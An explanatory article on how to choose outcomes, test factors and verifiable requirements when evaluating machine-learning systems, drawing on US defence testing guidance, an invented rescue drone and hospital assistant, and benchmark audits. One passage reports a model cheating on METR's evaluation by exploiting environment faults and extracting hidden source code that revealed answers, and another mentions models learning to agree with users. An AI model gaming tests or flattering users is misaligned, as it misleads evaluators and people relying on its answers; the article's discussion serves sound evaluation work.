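# Choosing outcomes, test factors and verifiable requirements for systems that learn

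## What has to be decided before a system that learns is tested?

Test and evaluation is the branch of engineering that measures how a product performs and judges whether it performs well enough for its intended use. Before any test begins, people must choose what to measure, which conditions to vary, and what result to accept. Through long practice, engineers have settled most of these choices for pumps and brakes, but far fewer for products whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as a camera that recognises pedestrians or a program that answers questions in ordinary language.

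### What makes a system learning-enabled

A *learning-enabled system* gets some of its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A program that learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs fits this definition, but a conventional spelling checker, which follows written rules, does not. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes training as letting a model find a procedure for calculating the answer, instead of having developers design one. The model goes through a large number of examples and is corrected whenever its output is wrong. A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them.

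A tester who can read a system's rules can often work out where they will fail. But a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no plain meaning in terms of its inputs and outputs. A tester can't tell from reading them how well the camera will work at dusk, and has to test it at dusk to find out.

A developer may freeze the parameters when training ends, so that each copy stays the same as the system tested, and the test results still apply, until someone installs a new version. The developer may instead let the system keep learning in operation, as a speech recogniser does when it adapts to its owner's voice, but its behaviour may then change after testing. The Department of Defense tells testers of such systems to account for performance that varies over time, and to check the worst case as well as the average whenever they repeat a test.

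A frozen system can still be unpredictable. Two runs under what look like the same conditions can produce different results, because some learned models react sharply to very small changes in their input and a tester can seldom reproduce an input exactly. For example, a camera pointed at the same hillside records slightly different pixels a second later.

### The order of work, on a pump

The vocabulary of testing is easier to explain with a product that does not learn. Suppose a factory needs a pump to cool a machine, and its engineers write that the pump shall deliver at least 100 litres of water per minute, at any lift up to 20 metres and any water temperature from 5 to 40 °C. That sentence is a *requirement*, a statement of what the product must do, under which conditions and how well. The *threshold* is the value at which the requirement counts as met, here 100 litres per minute. The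 *operating domain* is the stated range of conditions in which the product should work, here the ranges of lift and water temperature.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is the Pentagon official who oversees the realistic trials of major US weapons before full production. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) include a training course for the Director's staff that divides the work into seven steps. On the pump they go like this:

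1. *State the question.* The factory wants to know whether the pump delivers its 100 litres everywhere in the operating domain. If it wanted to know which conditions hurt the flow most, it would need a different test.
2. *Choose the outcomes.* An *outcome* is the quantity that a test records to judge the product (statisticians call it the response variable). Here it is the flow in litres per minute, read from a meter.
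3. *Choose the factors and levels.* A *factor* is a condition that may change the outcome, such as water temperature. A *level* is one of the values that the factor takes in the test, such as 20 °C.
4. *Choose a design.* The design fixes which combinations of levels to run, how often and in what order; with many factors it has to be a planned selection from the possible combinations.
5. *Run the test.* The testers set the factors they control, and write down the ones they cannot, such as a wandering supply voltage.
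6. *Analyse the results.* They estimate the flow under each condition, with a margin of uncertainty, and work out which factors moved it.
7. *Judge the result against the requirement.* They decide whether the pump is good enough.

In step 4, the tester shuffles the order of the runs because the system can change during the test. The course warns against firing all the short-range shots first and all the long-range shots last, because the crew improves with practice and long range would then look easier than it is. A pump also changes as its bearings wear in.

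DOT&E also separates statistical analysis from the judgement of whether a difference matters, which has to come from somebody who knows the machine. With enough runs, the factory could show beyond reasonable doubt that the pump delivers 112 litres in cold water and 109 in warm, but it has no reason to care about the difference because both figures clear the threshold.

Factors can also have an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of another. For example, warm water might not reduce the pump's flow at a low lift but might reduce it by a fifth at full lift. A worked example in the course uses sixteen runs of an air-to-ground missile. The factors are range, altitude, airspeed and the missile's variant (new or old), and the outcome is miss distance. The table below averages the printed results in groups of four. The course gives no unit for miss distance.

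| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

A tester who varied the range only at the lower airspeed would have concluded that range makes no difference. The average over all sixteen runs is 17.8, which is not typical of any of the four situations.

Steps 1 to 7 are *verification*, which checks whether the product meets its stated requirements, for example that the pump delivers 100 litres per minute. *Validation* checks whether the product, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use. For the pump, that means running the machine and seeing whether 100 litres per minute keeps it cool. If an engineer underestimated the machine's heat, the pump passes verification and fails validation.

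The words "verification" and "validation" cause confusion in machine learning. Developers use "validation data" to mean examples that they hold back during training to check and tune a model. A "validation accuracy" of 97 per cent is therefore not evidence that the requirement was the right one. The Department of Defense also defines verification and validation for simulations and for sets of training data.

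The seven steps also apply to learning-enabled systems, but the choice of factors and levels matters more than it did for the pump, because testers have weaker grounds for guessing how the system will behave between the tested conditions. Water and steel behave smoothly, so the pump's results at 20 and 40 °C support a fair guess about 30 °C. The Department of Defense makes the same point about aircraft, where the "performance envelope" (close to what is here called the operating domain) might be a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the permissible weather. Inside the envelope, behaviour changes gradually, and exceptions, such as speeds near that of sound, can be predicted from physics. For most uses of machine learning, no theory predicts the exceptions, and performance can be poor at scattered points in the middle of the domain as well as at its edges.

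### How US defence testing came to require this

Statisticians call this way of planning a test *design of experiments*. According to *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, military testing had no standard method until recently, and DOT&E's guidance on the subject dates from 2010.

In February 2009, technical staff from the military test agencies met DOT&E and two specialists from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they recommended that every test programme seriously consider design of experiments. The Director and heads of the test agencies endorsed the findings in DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009). According to the findings, a designed test will not necessarily need fewer resources than another adequate test.

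J. Michael Gilmore became Director that September and pushed harder. In DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Initiatives* (2009) he told his staff to review requirements while others were still developing them, and to check that they were unambiguous, testable, relevant to missions in combat and realistic. Then came DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010), a two-page memorandum on what he looked for before he approved a test plan:

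- a goal that reflects the whole mission in realistic conditions;
- quantitative outcomes tied to that mission;
- the factors that affect those outcomes, with good coverage of their levels;
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental tests (those made while engineers are still building the system) and operational ones;
- statistical measures of how much testing is enough.

Gilmore said that he wanted substance and no "cookbook", but he approved the plans, so he could enforce the list. Silvestrini, Parker and Sammito (2012) soon referred to "recent mandates" in *Design of Experiments for Information Technology Systems*. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), Gilmore acknowledged that all the operational test agencies had adopted the method to varying degrees, but told the Navy's agency that he was concerned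 it was not complying with the intent.

A few years later, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing sponsored its first workshop on the challenges of testing autonomous systems in 2015, and it sponsored more in 2019 and 2022, according to the web page *Autonomous Systems* from the Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, did not take effect until December 2024. The office had planned to publish a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems in 2024, but it came out in September 2025.

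The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) begins its list of difficulties with the requirements that testers receive, which are often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Gilmore had asked his staff to look out for untestable requirements sixteen years earlier.

### A search drone and its first requirement

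In an invented example, a mountain rescue service wants a small drone to search hillsides for missing people. It carries a colour camera and a thermal camera. A neural network, a common type of machine-learning model, processes the video and marks the operator's map wherever it detects a person. The developer trains the network on aerial pictures in which assistants have outlined the people, then freezes it before delivery. Hand-written software flies the drone. The operator looks at the picture for each mark and decides whether to send a team.

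The service's first draft of the requirement reads, "The drone shall detect people." The draft rightly does not mention neural networks, because the Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice, which a requirement should leave to the engineers. But a tester cannot plan even one flight from this sentence without making up the missing details.

| Open question | Two readings that a tester could defend | What someone has to choose |
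|---|---|---|
| Which people? | An adult standing in the open; a child lying half under a bush | Factors (size, posture, cover) and their levels |
| At what range? | From 30 metres up; from 120 metres up | A factor, and a limit of the operating domain |
| In what light? | A clear noon; darkness, with only the thermal camera of use | A factor, and a limit of the operating domain |
| What is a detection? | The network marks the right spot; the operator sees the mark and confirms a person | The outcome |
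| How often? | Nine people in ten on one pass; nine in ten after an hour of repeated passes | The outcome and its threshold |
| At what rate of false alarms? | One false mark per flight; fifty per flight | A second outcome and its threshold |

The last row is easy to forget. A drone that marked every sheep, stump and warm rock on the hillside would satisfy the draft, because it would also mark every person, but the operator would stop looking at the marks within an hour.

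The answer to "Which people?" also affects the result. Suppose the testers send out forty volunteers, half of them standing and half lying down. The drone finds all twenty who stand and fourteen of the twenty who lie down, which makes 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent. If four in five of the people the service really searches for are lying down, the same drone would find only 76 per cent of them. It would meet a threshold of 80 per cent in the test but miss it in real searches, even with no measurement error.

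The course in DOT&E's *Appendices* describes a similar case from the US Navy, in which the mine-detecting sonars on Virginia-class submarines were tested twice, the second time after an upgrade to one of the sonar arrays. The average probability of detecting a mine beyond the critical range appeared to have dropped. When the analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the upgraded array. The apparent drop came from the different mix of mines in the second minefield.

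DOT&E's example for a chemical agent detector, a probability of detection above 85 per cent within one minute, is a better requirement than the drone's draft. It specifies how often and how quickly the detector must detect an agent, but a tester would also need to know which agents, at what concentrations and in what weather. The rescue service can fill in its own table in the same way, although its draft is harder to fix because nobody can list in advance every way a person on a hillside may look to a camera.

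In his 2010 memorandum, Gilmore assigns the choice of questions, factors and levels to subject-matter experts, including both operators and engineers, at the start of planning. Both are useful in testing the drone, because a rescuer knows that lost people crawl under bushes to get out of the wind, and an engineer knows that sun-warmed rock can look like a body to a thermal camera.

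## How does an evaluator choose which outcomes to measure?

An evaluator starts from the decision that the test has to inform and works down to outcomes a tester can record in a log. In military trials, that decision is whether a service should pass a system on to full-rate production. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) advises people who design these trials to get as much useful information for the decision as the budget allows.

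The mountain rescue service currently sends out its foot teams as soon as a call comes in. It is deciding whether to launch the drone first and hold the teams back until the operator confirms a person. This would help only if the drone usually finds the person quickly and seldom leads a team to an empty spot. The service therefore needs to know how many minutes the drone takes from take-off to a confirmed find, and how many teams walk out for nothing.

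The testers need timing rules that lead two people watching the same flight to record the same result. They have to decide, for example, whether the clock runs during a battery change, how close the mark must be to the person, and what to enter if the drone never finds anyone. They might agree to count the minutes from take-off, including battery changes, until the operator confirms a spot within 20 metres of the volunteer's tracking beacon. If that hasn't happened after 90 minutes, they would stop the search and enter "over 90".

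The Department of Defense recommends a similar top-down approach in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The test team breaks the mission down until it knows what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how, and then sets its test objectives.

### Component scores and the whole search

The drone's developer can already count the neural network's mistakes with little effort, by running it overnight on thousands of labelled pictures. That count measures the performance of one component, but the service's decision depends on the effectiveness of the whole system, which includes the aircraft, the software that draws the map and the operator.

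Suppose the network flags 95 per cent of the frames that contain a person and only 1 per cent of the empty ones. Both figures look good. On a real hillside, though, perhaps 1 frame in 1,000 contains a person. With 100,000 such frames, the network would do this:

| | Person in the frame | Empty frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

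Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are real, or about 9 per cent. In general, if *s* is the share of person frames that the network flags, *f* the share of empty frames that it flags, and *p* the share of all frames that contain a person (the *base rate*), then

share of flags that are real = *s* × *p* ÷ [*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

The developer may never notice the problem, because people can appear in a far larger share of the test pictures than of the frames from a hillside. If half of the test pictures contain a person, *p* is 0.5, and 99 per cent of the same network's flags are real. To make half the flags real on the hillside without missing more people, the developer would have to cut the false flags from 1 in 100 empty frames to about 1 in 1,000.

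*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of frames containing a person that the network flags. *Accuracy*, the share of all frames that the network gets right, is much less useful here because it is 99.0 per cent for this network and 99.9 per cent for one that never flags anything. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, using the example of a program that always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming.

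The guidebook also warns against scores that combine precision and recall, such as the F1 score (their harmonic mean), because they give the two equal weight. The drone's network has an F1 score of 0.16. A network with the two figures swapped, so that 95 per cent of its flags were real but it flagged only 9 per cent of the person frames, would also score 0.16, although a rescuer would not consider the two networks equally good.

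Frame scores can also make the drone look worse than it is. A person usually stays in view for several frames, and the operator needs a flag in only one of them. If the network missed frames at random, it would miss a person in ten frames out of ten less than once in a billion passes. But someone lying under a bush is under it in all ten frames, so the misses tend to occur together. The service therefore can't work out from frame scores how often the drone will find people, and has to measure this by hiding volunteers and flying searches.

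The result also depends on the operator. If the software examines one frame a second, the network produces about 36 false flags an hour. Suppose the drone flags 95 per cent of the people it passes over, but the operator, worn down by false flags, accepts only 60 per cent of the correct ones. Together they find 57 per cent of the people. With a less sensitive network that flags 85 per cent, but raises so few false flags that the operator accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones, they find 81 per cent. The service should buy the less sensitive network, even though its recall is lower.

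To measure how well a human and machine perform together, the Department of Defense suggests in its guidebook measuring accuracy, response time, how closely the team carries out its instructions, and how well the human and the machine each understand the situation. Testers should allow for the operator's stress, workload and fatigue. This work takes time and specialist staff, and the department concedes that people under stress may not respond as predictably as the methods assume.

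Component scores are still useful because a developer can recompute them after every round of training. When a search fails, they also help to show whether the network or something else caused the failure.

### What a pass/fail outcome costs

The testers could record whether each search succeeds. A yes or no is easy to collect and explain, but this measure requires many trials.

Imagine that the service wants to know whether the drone does worse in bracken than on open ground, and that the true success rates are 80 and 90 per cent. The testers accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the *significance level*), and they want an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference if it is real (the *power*). The usual approximation for the number of trials in each condition is

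*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for the chosen significance level and power. With 0.8 and 0.9, *n* is 196. The service would need nearly 400 searches in all, which at four a day means more than three months of flying.

If the testers record a continuous quantity, such as the minutes to a find, the formula becomes

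*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* ÷ *δ*)²

where *δ* is the difference in averages that they want to notice and *σ* is the standard deviation, the typical spread between one search and the next. For a difference of one standard deviation, *n* is about 16.

The drop from 196 to 16 searches exaggerates the saving, because a shift of one standard deviation is a bigger change than a rise from 80 to 90 per cent. If the times follow a bell curve and success means beating a fixed limit, that rise corresponds to a shift of 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 81 searches per condition, which is still less than half of 196.

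Freeman and Lillard (2012), in *Continuous Metrics for Efficient and Effective Testing*, arrived at a similar saving for DOT&E's example of the chemical agent detector. They planned a test over sixteen combinations of temperature, water vapour, agent and concentration. To notice a change of ten percentage points, they needed 224 trials if the testers recorded only detection or non-detection, and 80 if they recorded the time until detection. (They accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm instead of 5.)

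They also analysed one set of made-up detection times both ways. The yes/no analysis put the probability of detection within a minute between 60.5 and 94.4 per cent, which leaves it unclear whether the 85 per cent requirement was met. Analysing the times themselves gave a range of 86.3 to 94.5 per cent, which would show that the requirement was met.

A continuous outcome also brings difficulties. The testers need better instruments, and a detector that never responds has no detection time. Statisticians can record such a trial as "longer than we waited", like the drone's "over 90". A harder problem is that calculating a probability from the times assumes that they follow a smooth curve. The Department of Defense warns that the errors of machine-learning models often lack smooth tails and that extreme outliers are not unusual. If the drone finds most people within ten minutes and never finds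 the rest, a curve fitted to the quick finds will overestimate the drone's chance of finding someone. The testers should therefore keep the count of failures alongside the times.

### Whether the number stands for the quality

The number of minutes to a confirmed find is close to what the rescue service cares about. There is no such direct measure of whether a language model can reason, so an evaluator must pick a task that stands in for reasoning. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to represent. The idea comes from psychology, where testers have long had to measure qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

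Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks handle this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and screened those with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then read the papers that passed and kept 445 benchmarks. For each one, the experts recorded the quality its makers claimed to measure, the task and score they used, and how they defended the claim.

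| What the reviewers recorded | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Test items taken only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Scoring by exact match with a set answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

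Even when a benchmark came with a definition, Bean and colleagues judged the definition contested in 47.8 per cent of cases, with "harmlessness" as one example. They also show that taking test questions from a convenient source can make a score misleading. The writers of a mathematics exam that bans calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models handle badly.

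These counts should be read with some caution. Agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 papers was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. A benchmark may still be good if its makers never defended it, but its users have to check that themselves.

One way to find out is to compare scores across benchmarks. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The scores should also separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The rescue service could apply both checks to the developer's picture test. If networks that score well on the pictures also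 find more volunteers on the hill, that supports the test. If the picture scores predict success at spotting sheep as well as they predict success at finding volunteers, they may only measure how well a network handles blurred video.

### The scoring rule is part of the outcome

A good task can still give a bad measure if the scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the program's code, and writes a correction. The correction counts as a success only if it passes all of the automatic tests, which the model can't see.

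OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because one of the company's models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working correction failed if its author had called the function something else.
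- In 18.8 per cent, the tests also checked for things that the description had left out. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the harder problems that the audit covered. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so bad scoring could explain much of the apparent room for improvement. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because the benchmark is used to grade its models, but the problems are public, so others can check them.

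Scoring can also be too generous. OpenAI found that one of its models had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case the model used the software's release notes, which it had seen in training. The company recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after a second audit estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass.

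Automatic tests of this kind measure only the end result, but for many systems it also matters how they reach it. The Department of Defense notes that an autonomous system may have to avoid getting in the way of allies and bystanders while it does its task, which can add requirements. For example, the service won't want to count a search as successful if the drone finds a lost walker by flying through the path of a rescue helicopter.

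When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's methods. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

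If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it excludes them, the time horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours. The 71-hour figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

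Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done within the rules. Someone who worries about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might prefer to count cheating as success, but a model that finds the answer to a programming task by cheating has not shown that it could write the program. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not capable of fully automating AI research.

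Refusals need a scoring rule too. Take an invented assistant that answers patients' questions from a hospital's leaflets. Of 100 test questions, the leaflets answer 80, and for the other 20 the assistant ought to say that it doesn't know. Two versions give these results:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 32 | 6 |
| Correct refusals | 0 | 18 |
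| Needless refusals | 0 | 12 |

Assistant A scores higher if the evaluator counts only right answers. If correct refusals also count, B scores 82 to A's 68, and B misleads far fewer patients. The evaluator still has to record needless refusals, because an assistant that refused every question would never give a wrong answer.

The hospital can put its preference into the score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. An answer that has probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which beats a refusal only if *q* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). If *k* is 0, any answer with a chance of being right beats a refusal, but if *k* is 3, the answer must be more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Somebody at the hospital has to choose *k*, since it represents how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

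The drone also needs a way to report that it couldn't search an area. If fog fills a gully, the map should mark it "not searched", because an unmarked gully looks to the operator like one with nobody in it.

### Averages and rare severe failures

Two drones might each mark 100 people on the map. The first puts 99 marks within 5 metres of the person and one mark 2 kilometres away, in the next valley. The second is always 25 metres out. Both have an average error of about 25 metres, but only the first would send a team to the wrong valley.

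| | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 25 m | 25 m |
| Root mean square error | 200 m | 25 m |
| Worst error | 2,000 m | 25 m |

The root mean square gives large errors more weight because it squares each error before averaging and then takes the square root. The Department of Defense points out that a developer can train a model to do better in the worst case, but that this usually makes its average performance worse. The rescue service should therefore tell the developer before training begins whether it wants a better worst case or a better average.

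Evaluators should also count severe failures separately. If the drone reports that it searched a gully it never flew over, someone may die there, yet an average over hundreds of searches will barely change. Showing that such a failure is rare enough takes many more trials than measuring an average, so the testers may have to look for it in the conditions most likely to cause it.

### Naming one outcome in advance

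The service now has a long list of outcomes, including minutes to a find, wasted walks, map errors, near misses with helicopters and gullies wrongly reported as searched. A long list lets the supplier pick whichever result makes the drone look best. Even if a new version of the drone is no better than the old one, testers who compare the two on ten unrelated outcomes, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive on each, have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

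Evaluators usually address this by naming a *primary outcome* before the first flight. The service writes it into the test plan, along with its scoring rule and the result that would count as good enough. It reports the other outcomes whatever the results, but a good result on one of them doesn't make up for failing on the primary outcome. METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure partly serves the same purpose, because it fixes the choice of headline figure before anyone has seen the alternatives.

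Some outcomes are too important to be secondary. The service may require the drone to pass on both how long it takes to make a find and how many near misses it has with helicopters. This doesn't make a bad drone more likely to pass, since it would have to get lucky more than once, but it can make a good one fail. If a good drone has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five unrelated outcomes, it passes all five only a third of the time. The service must then fly more searches or require fewer outcomes.

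An outcome named early may still be the wrong one. If operators ignore half of the marks during the searches, the service should report this even though it wasn't in the plan, then make the share of marks ignored the primary outcome of a new test.

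## Which factors might change the outcome, and how are they found?

The rescue service has decided to time each search from take-off to a confirmed find. It now needs to list the conditions that could change that time. A factor left off the list still affects the results, and the testers may attribute its effect to something else. Suppose they search bracken in the mornings and open ground in the afternoons. If searches take longer over open ground, the ground may be the cause, or rocks warmed by the afternoon sun may have been hard to tell from a person in the thermal image. The testers can't tell which from those flights, however carefully they analyse them.

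### Where candidate factors come from

Testers can find factors using the same breakdown of the task that helps them choose outcomes. For each step, they ask what could slow or spoil it. The Department of Defense tells test teams to break down the system as well, and to document every relevant input and output. For the drone, wind and battery charge could affect the flying step. Light, height above the ground, and how much of the person a bush hides could affect the network's step, and fatigue could affect the operator's.

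Testers can borrow a list of factors for weather and terrain. Standard 34503 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) gives makers of self-driving vehicles a common way to describe an operating domain, under three main headings. *Scenery* covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and traffic lights. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The rescue service could use the same headings for a hillside, listing boulders and slopes under scenery, fog and radio coverage under environmental conditions, and sheep, other walkers and the drone's own speed under dynamic elements.

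ISO also distinguishes the conditions that a vehicle's makers designed it for from the conditions where someone intends to use it. The two often differ, so ISO recommends tests inside the designed domain, at its boundary and outside it. If the drone's developer designed it for winds up to 35 kilometres per hour, the service still has to find out what happens when a stronger gust arrives during a search. The standard doesn't cover the basic test procedures for these conditions, so testers still have to decide how to produce or measure fog.

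A list of weather and terrain doesn't cover what happens inside the machine, so testers also need an architecture diagram, which shows the system's parts and the connections between them. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, calls the diagram critical because each part and each connection may be a source of factors. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.) If the drone's network runs on a computer on the ground, the diagram shows a radio link between the camera and the network. The link compresses the video, which can blur a distant person into the heather, and a rescuer would probably never think of compression as a factor.

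Hazard analysis works backwards from an accident. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers name the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. They then look for circumstances that would lead to each harmful case. For the drone, a command to return to base could come too late if a tailwind on the way out becomes a headwind on the way home, so the engineers add wind direction to the list of factors, which already includes wind speed.

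The Department of Defense summarises a 2023 case study of this method by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews were complete, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned unclear handovers between the human and the machine. This is only one case, and the department warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on who does the analysis.

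The tester can find candidate factors by looking for conditions that are rare in the training data. If the developer took nearly all the pictures in summer, season and snow cover are candidates. If nearly everyone in the pictures wore a bright jacket, clothing colour is another. The tester should also look for conditions that always occur together, since the network may have learned to rely on the wrong one.

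Users have habits that the designers didn't plan for. An operator may fly higher than the manual recommends to cover more ground, or launch from the car park because it's raining. O’Brien notes that people who use language models forget things, express themselves vaguely and become less careful about checking facts. A tester can find such habits by watching people work, then include them in the test.

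### Vary it, hold it fixed or write it down

These sources will produce more factors than anyone can test. Testers can vary a factor deliberately, hold it at one value, or let it change and record it.

Varying a factor gives the best evidence of its effect but requires more flights. Holding it fixed takes little effort, but the result applies only to the value chosen, so a test flown entirely in July is not evidence about January. Recording a factor takes only slightly more effort, but the testers can't choose its values. If every windy day is also cold, they can't tell from their notes whether the wind or the cold slowed the drone down.

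The choice depends on whether the testers can control the factor, how much it varies in real searches, and how likely it is to matter. The rescue service might arrive at this list:

| Factor | Where the service found it | Treatment | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Steps of the task | Vary | In the open; half under a bush; only the legs showing |
| Light | Operating-domain headings | Vary | Noon; dusk; night |
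| Height of flight | Users' habits | Vary | 30 m, as in the manual; 120 m, as flown in a hurry |
| Clothing | Training data | Vary | Bright jacket; dull jacket |
| Operator's time on shift | Steps of the task | Vary | First hour; fourth hour |
| Video compression | Architecture diagram | Hold fixed | The setting on the delivered drone |
| Wind speed and direction | Hazard analysis | Record | Measured at take-off and landing |
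| Sheep in the area | Operating-domain headings | Record | Counted from the video afterwards |

The version of the network also stays fixed during the test, although later versions will raise the question again.

Levels should mean something to the people who will read the results. O'Brien gives the example of an experiment at −40, 22 and 52 °C, temperatures that are easier to relate to as "Arctic in winter", "room temperature" and "Death Valley in summer". The testers also need numbers, because one person may call dusk what another calls late afternoon. For cover, the service could define "half under a bush" as 40 to 60 per cent of the body visible from above, so that a second team could repeat the test.

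Testers also have to choose levels at which the outcome is uncertain. According to the Department of Defense, tests that the AI will obviously fail or easily pass produce little useful evidence. It recommends first running large batches of cheap tests on single components to find the conditions worth an expensive trial. For example, if the network finds everyone in pictures taken at noon but no one in pictures taken at midnight without the thermal camera, the service will learn most from test flights around dusk.

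### Factors for systems built on language models

A language model has no weather, so its testers need a different list. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army's evaluation centre, compiled one from the research literature. She assumes a common design, *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the model answers from a fixed set of documents, the *corpus*. The invented hospital assistant that answers patients from leaflets would work this way. O’Brien offers long lists of suggestions, from which these are examples:

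| Group | Factor | Examples of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Knowledge of the subject | Novice; mid-career; advanced |
| Users | Time available | Less than typical; typical; more than typical |
| Prompts | Typing errors | None; one or more, in a key word or a minor one |
| Prompts | Error in reasoning | False supposition; mistaken facts |
| Tasks | Mental difficulty | Ranked from simple recall upwards |
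| Documents | Readability by machine | Digital from the start; good scan; poor scan |
| Documents | Topic is in the corpus | Yes; no |
| System | Configuration | One for each round of tests |
| Answers | Sources needed | One document; two; two or more that contradict each other |

Several of these factors suit a paired test. To test the effect of typing errors, the evaluator writes each question twice, once with an error and once without. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a difference in the success rate comes from the typing error or from chance, not from harder questions.

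O'Brien recommends the same approach for the direction of a question. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. Current models may do better, but the paired test is easy enough to repeat on them.

The table includes the false supposition because developers train models partly on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user. A patient might ask the hospital's assistant, "Since I can drink alcohol with these tablets, how much is safe?" If the leaflet forbids alcohol, the right answer has to contradict the patient. O'Brien suggests including enough questions of this kind to support a statistical conclusion, along with questions whose right answer is "no", questions that contain words such as "except", and questions that the corpus can't answer.

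Some of the factors O'Brien lists are really outcomes. Her answer factors include "is successful" and "is consistent", which nobody can know until the system has replied. Her user factors include task success rate and total task time, each with the levels "without LLM" and "with LLM". These are also outcomes, and the factor is whether the person has the system.

Testers can check whether something is a factor by asking whether they could write down its value before the run. The number of leaflets needed to answer a question passes, because the tester can work it out from the corpus. "Is a negative" is a factor if it means that the correct answer is "no", but an outcome if it means that the assistant said "no". If an analyst confuses the two and looks only at questions on which the assistant said "no", the sample depends on the assistant's behaviour and leaves out the dangerous cases, in which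 the assistant should have said "no" but agreed with the patient.

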